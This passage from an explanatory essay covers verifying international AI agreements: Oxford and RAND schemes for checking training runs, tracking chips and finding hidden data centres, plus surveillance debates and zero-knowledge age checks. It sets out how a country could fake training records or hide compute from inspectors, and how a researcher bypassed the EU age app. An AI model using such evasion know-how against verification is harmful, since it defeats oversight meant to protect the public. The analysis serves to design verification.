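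The country could cheat by choosing preloads that suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. A country that prepared one set for a fake would get caught half the time in one round, and over 99.9% of the time after ten.

AI is harder to inspect because there may be no object to compare. If an agreement banned a kind of training run, proving that none took place would mean accounting for all the computing power that could have performed one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore starts with where AI chips are and how their owners use them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects, and the most advanced models need a lot of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025)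 estimates that the computing power used to train such models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade.

### The Oxford scheme

The most detailed plan comes from a group led by researchers at Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that the countries distrust each other and that even military AI might need checking. If country B wants to check country A, the scheme works roughly as follows:

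1. Both countries inspect A's data centre. Afterwards, cameras and other sensors watch for tampering, but can't tell what the chips are computing.
2. Purpose-built network hardware sits between groups of chips. It keeps a full record of the traffic for A and sends B only cryptographic commitments to that record.
3. The two countries jointly build and guard a second data centre, preferably in a neutral country.
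4. A sends its encrypted records there, and the computers confirm that they match the commitments B already holds.
5. The computers test the records against the agreed rules, for example by re-running parts of a training run.
6. Both countries learn the verdict, and the data centre deletes A's records.

There is too much traffic between individual chips to record it all, so the network hardware would record only what enters and leaves each group of chips, such as a rack of 72. The countries could also produce the commitments using the attestation features already in some AI chips. If they used both methods, A would have to defeat two different kinds of hardware to falsify its records.

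Both countries can read the code that runs in the neutral data centre, but B keeps some of its test questions secret so that A can't train its model to pass them. The questions may also be dangerous, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge.

Some cases will need human judgement, but human assessors will remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor inside the neutral data centre could answer each question with only a yes or no, perhaps using a flag that both sides can see from outside. The assessor might then agree not to work for a government or an AI company for several years. The researchers also consider isolating assessors for years, but think this would be unworkable in most situations.

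### A limit on large training runs

Suppose countries A and B agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A declares a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so the declared run took about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is within the limit.

A gives the neutral data centre its training data, code and settings, and the weights saved at the end of each of 1,000 segments. The data centre picks 30 segments at random and re-runs them. Each re-run should turn one saved copy into the next, apart from small rounding differences. This takes 3% of the original computation. If a tenth of the segments were false, the data centre would find at least one about 96% of the time.

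But A might need to falsify only one segment. It could secretly train the model for twice as long as it declared, then hide the extra training in a single segment where the weights suddenly improve. Thirty random checks would find that segment only 3% of the time, so the data centre should also re-run the segments in which the model changed most. A could also start the declared run from weights it had already trained in secret. The agreement could rule this out by requiring A to generate the starting weights from a public random number, so that the data centre can reproduce them.

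These checks wouldn't reveal a separate run that A never mentioned. B can look for one by comparing the declared work with the data centre's total capacity. Suppose A has 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. The declared run would take them about 87 days. If power meters show that the chips were working for 180 days, A has to explain the other 93, which is enough time for another 6.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. If A spent that time continuing the same run, the total would be over the limit. A may have used the chips for something innocent, such as answering customers' questions, and could use its other committed records to prove it.

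A simpler method is to restrict how A may connect its chips, so that a very large run becomes slow and expensive. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that this could make violations about 100 times as costly. B would learn almost nothing about A's work. But the restriction would slow permitted work too, and the countries might have to rearrange a lot of hardware if they later changed the limit.

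The countries could also lock the chips until the neutral data centre approves a training plan and issues a licence. This prevents violations instead of detecting them, but whoever controls the licences could use them to shut down a rival's AI industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk.

Even a perfectly verified limit on computation would gradually lose its value, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from fewer calculations. Such a limit therefore mainly gains time for other defences.

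### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues think countries could design and install verification devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take years. The table gives their estimates for several types of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
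| Giving another country AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

AI in weapons is difficult to check partly because weapons move. Sensors in a fixed data centre can monitor the hardware continuously, but a timed measurement from a sensor on a military vehicle could help an enemy locate the vehicle.

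Agents that use the internet are also hard to verify. The scheme depends on recording everything that enters and leaves the data centre, but an agent can call an outside program that does part of the work elsewhere. Harack and colleagues say their method alone can't verify such work, and warn that the problem may not have a solution. This is a serious limitation because developers now sell agents for everyday work.

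The estimate of several months also seems optimistic for the network hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that devices able to record all the traffic between AI chips would require changes to proprietary equipment, some of which manufacturers package with the chips. Recording only the traffic between larger groups of chips would be easier, but would reveal less about what happens inside each group.

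### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues would not rely on one method. They propose six "layers" of verification that could each provide evidence if the others failed.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Manufacturers may be unable to fix flaws in chips they have already sold |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data moving between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
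| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements show how hard the chips worked | Small violations can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees see some of their employer's declarations and can report false ones | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what employees tell them | Some people lie well |
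| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it about 95% of the time. The real chance could be much lower because the failures may be related. For example, a small team of loyal employees would make both whistleblowing and interviews less effective.

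At each layer, inspectors have to answer four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres did any other work, and whether there are undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues note that a cheating country will exploit whichever question inspectors are least able to answer. If country B can't detect a secret data centre, country A can break the rules there while submitting perfect records from all the others.

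### Finding an undeclared data centre

At the speed in the example above, 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to pass the limit, and 2,000 chips would take about four years. A secret project therefore needs thousands of chips or a lot of time, although better algorithms would reduce both.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track AI chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose country A's register lists a million chips, but A has moved 20,000 of them to a secret site. If country B asks to see 150 chips chosen at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. If A has moved only 2,000, B would need to check about 1,500 for the same chance.

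This works only if the register is complete and A can't show inspectors a counterfeit. Chips would need identifiers that are hard to copy, and inspectors would need access to chip factories. They would also have to find chips sold before the register began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023. Smugglers have allegedly taken restricted American chips to China, which suggests how hard it could be to track chips.

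Satellites can help find suspicious buildings, and infrared images can show the heat they give off. A country could try to hide a data centre underground, underwater or inside another type of facility. But only a few companies know how to build underwater data centres, and hiring one would mean more people could report the project. Suppliers of other specialised equipment might also notice an unexplained order.

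An advanced AI project would be hard to keep secret, partly because so many people work on one. The developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A project that split its chips among many small sites would be harder to see from space, but employees could still report it. This safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, though some people would probably still have to build the sites and manage the project.

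Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months. The limit is reasonable because it spares ordinary companies and people with home computers from inspection, but most of the proposed checks would miss someone who does something dangerous with a small number of chips.

### Could the inspectors' devices spy?

A network tap or power sensor could contain a hidden transmitter, or a switch that lets a rival sabotage the data centre. Power readings are risky even if the sensor contains neither. Harack and colleagues cite a finding that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times per second can extract data from the model it is running. Combining the readings over longer periods removes this danger and would still show how long the chips had been working.

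Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, public design for the devices, watch them being made, and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection, and the inspected country would control how much information leaves the building. Its staff would accompany any inspectors, as happens in nuclear inspections.

The tests could also leak secrets. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", a million tests reveal at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The weights in the earlier example would be about a terabyte, so B couldn't steal the model this way. But one bit is enough to answer a question such as whether A trained its model on submarine designs. A therefore needs to approve the tests' code as well as limit the size of their output, and approving the code is difficult when B keeps some of the test content secret.

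A register of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk.

### Hardware that both sides trust

B can't confirm by inspection that an advanced AI chip has no secret features, because examining its whole structure would destroy it. Chip makers' security record isn't reassuring either. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

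This is a strong reason to put the verification hardware outside the AI chips. A device that only records traffic or measures power doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory. American and Soviet technical teams collaborated on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Publishing the designs and offering rewards for finding flaws would also let outside experts examine them.

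The neutral data centre may be the hardest part to secure, because it would hold both countries' secrets. Harack and colleagues believe no civilian AI data centre can currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. They think construction could begin now, but acknowledge that making the facility secure enough may be impossible.

### What people have tested

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) cites the enclave test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that parts of this approach already work. But the participants in that test and in Google's double-blind audit wanted the tests to succeed, and none was a government trying to deceive a rival. Neither test had to account for all of a data centre's work or look for a hidden data centre.

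Harack thinks the method is ready for wide use with commercial models, but doesn't trust today's hardware to keep state secrets safe from the United States or China. That seems right, because a company with a trade secret can accept some risk of a break-in, but a military that expects its rival to spend years looking for a flaw needs much stronger protection.

A useful next test would give one team a small data centre and a secret goal, such as training a model above an agreed size. A second team would try to catch the first using only the agreed devices and records. Repeating the test with honest teams would show how often the checks lead to false accusations.

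### An incident hotline is not verification

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) report. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. China calls this the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House prefers the term "super intelligence".

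The channel would let one government contact the other quickly during a crisis. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The channel's terms are also unsettled. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

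The dialogue could eventually lead to verification, but it hasn't yet produced a verifiable public limit on training or use. Before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a useful start, because countries need to agree on what a test measures before they can rely on its results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

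Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. New American restrictions on AI chips had already increased tensions, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the restrictions to test the improved relationship. They may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

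The dispute over chip exports could also give the United States and China a reason to try verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it might not need such broad bans. American companies could then sell more chips, and China could get more computing power. But China would have to accept foreign monitoring devices in its data centres, and the United States would have to trust those devices enough to allow the sales. The two governments could start with a small commercial data centre that does no military work, where a failure would do much less harm.

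## Can verification replace monitoring, or does it add to it?

Verification can replace some monitoring of AI systems whose owners cooperate, but not monitoring of people who stay outside the scheme. If proofs are easy to produce, organisations may also be encouraged to demand evidence they would never otherwise have asked for.

### Models that nobody declares

A developer can prove what its own model did, but the proof doesn't cover an open model that someone runs on a computer at home. Suppose the AI services that publish proofs handle 95% of all AI use, and every proof is sound. Someone planning an attack could still use a model outside those services, and the proofs would then miss the use that mattered most.

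Inspectors looking for undeclared data centres have a similar problem, but a home computer is much easier to hide. Monitoring by AI companies has the same gap. Anthropic found GTG-1002 because the group used Claude. To find someone using a private model, the authorities would have to watch private computers or the people who use them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers when surveillance on that scale might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons weren't a black ball, partly because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what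 would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

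- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He argues for surveillance largely by ruling out other solutions. Keeping a discovery secret fails if someone else can rediscover it, and restricting materials fails if every home already has them. Punishment doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual. Halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require thousands of them or just one. A state would therefore have to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack.

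In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Encryption would offer no protection, because the cameras would record what people typed and read. Such a system could also detect the use of private AI models.

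Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it's true. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance and acknowledges that it could help despots stay in power. He considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days while the system would take years to build. But he admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

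### Replies to Bostrom

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing. Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people, which weakens the first objection. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. But he gives no data to support that figure, and the case for watching everyone depends heavily on it.

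The surveillance would also have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom suggests that after bombs had ruined a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, even that ratio would require the system to catch every plotter and wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000.

Vitalik Buterin has argued for speeding up the development of defensive technologies such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, and for making them open and verifiable so that people needn't trust a central authority. Good air filters help against an airborne pathogen whichever AI model helped to design it, so this defence doesn't depend on finding private models. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, but points out that this isn't enough if defence remains much harder than attack.

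Another approach is to make surveillance reveal less. In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel gave the example of a thief who robs several banks. The police might collect the records of phone towers near each bank, which cover tens of thousands of people, and look for a phone that appears in all of them. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data, so the police would learn only the one or two names that appear in every set of records. Garfinkel said he believed Estonia was using a similar method to detect tax fraud, but according to his 2021 report, *Tour Of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Estonia never adopted the system.

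That report describes a hypothetical version for a whole country. Technology companies would keep their users' data, and a government agency would run a program on the data to look for signs of crime. The agency would see only a list of suspects and might need a judge's approval to see more. An independent body would check how often the program flagged innocent people.

Garfinkel considers this infeasible with current technology, because it would require an enormous amount of computation and no program detects rare crimes such as terrorism accurately enough. The companies would also need access to their users' data. The system would reduce the harm to privacy, but it would miss anything the companies couldn't read, including what people do with AI on their own computers. Garfinkel also warns that it would help to enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones.

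A more practical response is to monitor the scarce things an attacker needs. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Someone who used a private model to learn how to make a pathogen would still have to order the DNA from one of these companies. This seems much better than watching everyone, but it doesn't work for attacks that need only software. For those, potential victims have to monitor their own systems, as Hugging Face did when it cut off OpenAI's agents.

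### Is refusal a confession?

Some advocates of verification argue that when a check carries no significant risk, refusing it amounts to a confession. They say the right to privacy belongs to people, not to companies, governments or machines. Institutions may have legitimate secrets, they add, but a well-designed check wouldn't reveal them.

A cloud provider might promise not to train AI on its customers' files. A program that both sides have inspected could compare the files with the training data and output only "yes" or "no". The provider could no longer object that the check would expose its trade secrets, so the most obvious remaining reason to refuse would be that it had broken its promise. If nobody had built a suitable check yet, an honest provider could help to build one. Treating refusal as guilt would also make cheating less attractive, because a cheat couldn't escape the consequences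 by refusing.

This is a good argument against institutions that use secrecy as an excuse, but a refusal is strong evidence of guilt only if honest institutions almost never refuse. Suppose 10 of 100 providers secretly train on customers' files, and all 10 refuse the check. If every honest provider accepts, a refusal proves guilt. If 30% of the 90 honest providers also refuse, only 10 of the 37 refusals (27%) come from guilty providers.

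A common example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after misusing billions of dollars of customers' deposits. FTX hadn't adopted proof of reserves, a method that uses a hash tree to let each customer check that the exchange has counted their balance. But several large exchanges that survived published their first such proofs only after FTX collapsed, so anyone who took a missing proof to mean misconduct would have accused them too.

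#### Why an honest company might refuse

A company may object to the question it is asked. For example, a provider might train only on files from customers who agreed. If asked whether it trains on customers' files, it would have to answer "yes", and a valid proof of that answer would make it look dishonest.

A company may also worry that answers to a series of questions will together reveal something it wants to keep private. Suppose it spent between zero and $1,024 million on training a model, and a competitor wants to know the figure. The competitor could ask whether it was more than $512 million, then keep halving the range. Ten answers would narrow the figure down to within $1 million, even though no single answer revealed much.

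Errors are another reason for caution. An honest company that agrees to enough checks will probably fail one by mistake. If the company has no way to contest the result, refusing the checks may be the sensible choice.

A small developer may be unable to afford the check. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most limited type of audit would cost at least $300,000. A rule that treated refusal as guilt would favour large companies, unless whoever demanded the check paid for it or the rule exempted small developers.

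Someone also has to establish that the check is safe. In Google's double-blind audit, people spent most of their time on legal agreements and code review. This is harder for rival states, because no existing data centre could reliably protect their secrets from each other. A government that refuses an inspection today may therefore only be protecting ordinary military secrets.

Large companies can deal with most of these objections, so one that refuses a check should at least have to explain why to an independent body. If the company said the check would expose its model's design, the body could propose a narrower check or a different place to run it. If the company still refused after the body had addressed its objections, the public would have good reason to suspect it.

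#### People, and institutions that protect them

The argument rightly leaves out individuals. A job applicant who won't prove that she has no criminal record may think the employer shouldn't ask, and she has much less power than the employer.

In practice, it's hard to verify machines and institutions without exposing individuals. An AI agent's log describes its user's life, and a newspaper's secrets can protect people. Suppose a newspaper agrees to prove that certain officials aren't among its sources. If it does this for nine officials and refuses for the tenth, it has probably exposed the tenth as a source. It can protect the source only by refusing every time, even when the answer would be harmless.

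Private proofs can also put pressure on people to disclose information when no rule requires it. Suppose ten people apply to rent a flat, with debts of £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £10,000. Each can prove that her debt is below an amount she chooses. The applicant who owes least does so to improve her chances. The landlord now knows that the remaining nine owe more on average than the original ten did, which gives the next applicant a reason to prove her debt too. This continues until only the person with the largest debt has proved nothing, and the landlord can infer that she owes the most. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves the landlord knowing roughly what every applicant owes.

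### Age checks as a warning

Organisations sometimes don't ask for evidence because people would object to the loss of privacy. A proof that removes this objection makes it easier for them to ask. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues that this has already happened in AI, where techniques that protect privacy have let developers extract more data and new kinds of data while complying with the rules. One such technique is private set intersection, which developers can use to find matches between datasets when they assemble data for AI. Garfinkel's bank robbery example uses the same technique.

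Online age checks are the best-documented parallel. About half of US states require them in some form, and EU countries are introducing an app for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opposes all mandatory online age checks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026) sets out the EFF's case against using zero-knowledge proofs for these checks.

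#### What the proof hides and what it doesn't

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a visitor's name and date of birth from a website, but an issuer has to check her age first and give her a credential. EFF warns that the issuer could track each use of the credential, and that an authoritarian government could pressure the issuer to cut someone off from a service. The EU also plans to put the age check inside a larger digital wallet that can hold passports, driving licences and financial information, so a security failure could expose those too.

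According to EFF, in August 2026 the EU app's zero-knowledge features worked only in a demonstration version that most people couldn't get. A security researcher had also used a quickly built browser extension to make the app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. That flaw affects the check's reliability, not its privacy, but a check this easy to bypass gives children little protection while burdening everyone else.

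Some adults can't use these age-verification systems because they have no document that the issuer accepts, and better cryptography won't change that. EFF argues that checks tied to digital IDs or financial databases exclude people, and that software that estimates age from a face has high error rates, particularly across race and gender. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, describes research at the browser company Brave that raises similar concerns about exclusion and new points of control.

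#### The industry's reply

Iain Corby, who heads the trade association for age-check providers, replies that EFF blames a sound technology for bad implementations. A good system can have several issuers, keep them from learning where people use their proofs, and prevent websites from linking a person's visits. Corby supports regular audits against international standards, which now include one on age checks and another on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect privacy. He compares such systems to the messaging app Signal, which someone could in theory alter so that it no longer keeps messages secret.

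Corby is right that tracking by the issuer isn't inevitable, because websites can check some credentials without contacting the issuer. But the EU app shows that a good design doesn't help people whose version lacks the promised protection, so an audit has to cover the software they use. Corby's reply also doesn't address people without documents, or whether a website should ask for anyone's age at all.

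#### Did private proofs create the demand?

Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) argues that the "privacy-preserving" label has won over EU officials, Trump-aligned think tanks and progressive Democrats. The label has probably made age checks easier to defend. But several US states passed age-check laws before zero-knowledge age proofs were in practical use, so the proofs can't be the main cause of those laws.

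If a law already requires an age check, a private proof is better than uploading a passport. But lawmakers and companies may add more checks because private proofs seem harmless. An AI provider could ask users to prove that they are adults, then that they live in a permitted country, then that they have a chemistry qualification before it answers certain questions. Each request might be reasonable, but together they would reveal a lot about each user.

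### What twenty answers reveal

Suppose a city has 1,048,576 people, and someone answers a series of independent yes-or-no questions. Each question splits the remaining people in half.

| Answers given | People who still match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

Even if each proof revealed only its one answer, the twenty answers together would still identify her. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers would be enough to distinguish everyone on Earth.

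Real questions usually reveal less, because they don't split people evenly. If 80% of people would answer "yes" to each question, about 47 people in the city would give the same answers to every question as someone who says "yes" 16 times and "no" 4 times. Overlapping questions, such as whether someone is over 65 and whether she is retired, also reveal less. But a postcode could easily identify one person among those 47.

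Somebody can combine the answers only if they can tell that the same person gave them, which is harder if she uses a different identifier on each website.

### Limiting the number of demands

One remedy is to limit how many questions an organisation can ask, but four websites that each asked five questions could still combine the answers. A person's own device could keep a count across all websites and warn them when their answers come close to identifying them. The count should stay on the device, since a central one would itself record their activity.

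Differential privacy already uses a similar limit, the total epsilon. Barez, Friend and colleagues point out in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that these privacy budgets are hard to explain to non-experts, and that an attacker can combine leaked statistics with other data. Under a simple cap on questions, a person who had used up her answers on shops might be unable to prove her age to a pharmacy.

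Limits on who may ask, and why, therefore matter more. EFF notes that in places without comprehensive privacy laws, few rules restrict what organisations can ask the holder of a digital ID. Lawmakers could require these organisations to state a purpose and show that they need the answer, as European authorities must when they ask for the source code of a high-risk AI system. Regulators could also share a company's answers with one another under the same confidentiality rules, so that small developers wouldn't have to prove the same thing several times.

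A public register would show how demands were growing. Each organisation would list its questions, its reasons, how often it asked and how many people failed, without naming anyone. Outsiders could then notice if several agencies were asking questions that together identified people. An agency might need to delay publishing some details of secret investigations, but it could still publish totals. Without such records, even legislators may not know what to question. Barez and colleagues list the American programme "Quiet Skies", which secretly scored air travellers, among systems that legislators discovered only through leaks.

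Zero-knowledge proofs could help here too, with the government as the prover. Garfinkel describes a protocol by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll for algorithms that select people for searches or tax audits. The people affected can check that an auditing body approved the algorithm, without learning how it works. The auditing body can check that the agency uses that algorithm, without seeing anyone's personal data. The monitoring continues, but the agency can't secretly change the rules for the decisions the protocol covers. An undeclared algorithm would escape this check, just as a private AI model does.

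People also need a way to appeal. If a proof returns only "no", the person can't tell whether she was refused because she is too young, her record is wrong or the software failed. Someone with access to the record has to be able to correct it, and in the meantime the person needs another way to get the service, such as showing a document in person. She should also be able to challenge the website's reason for asking. If an independent body decides that the website had no good reason, it should be able to stop the website from asking anyone else.
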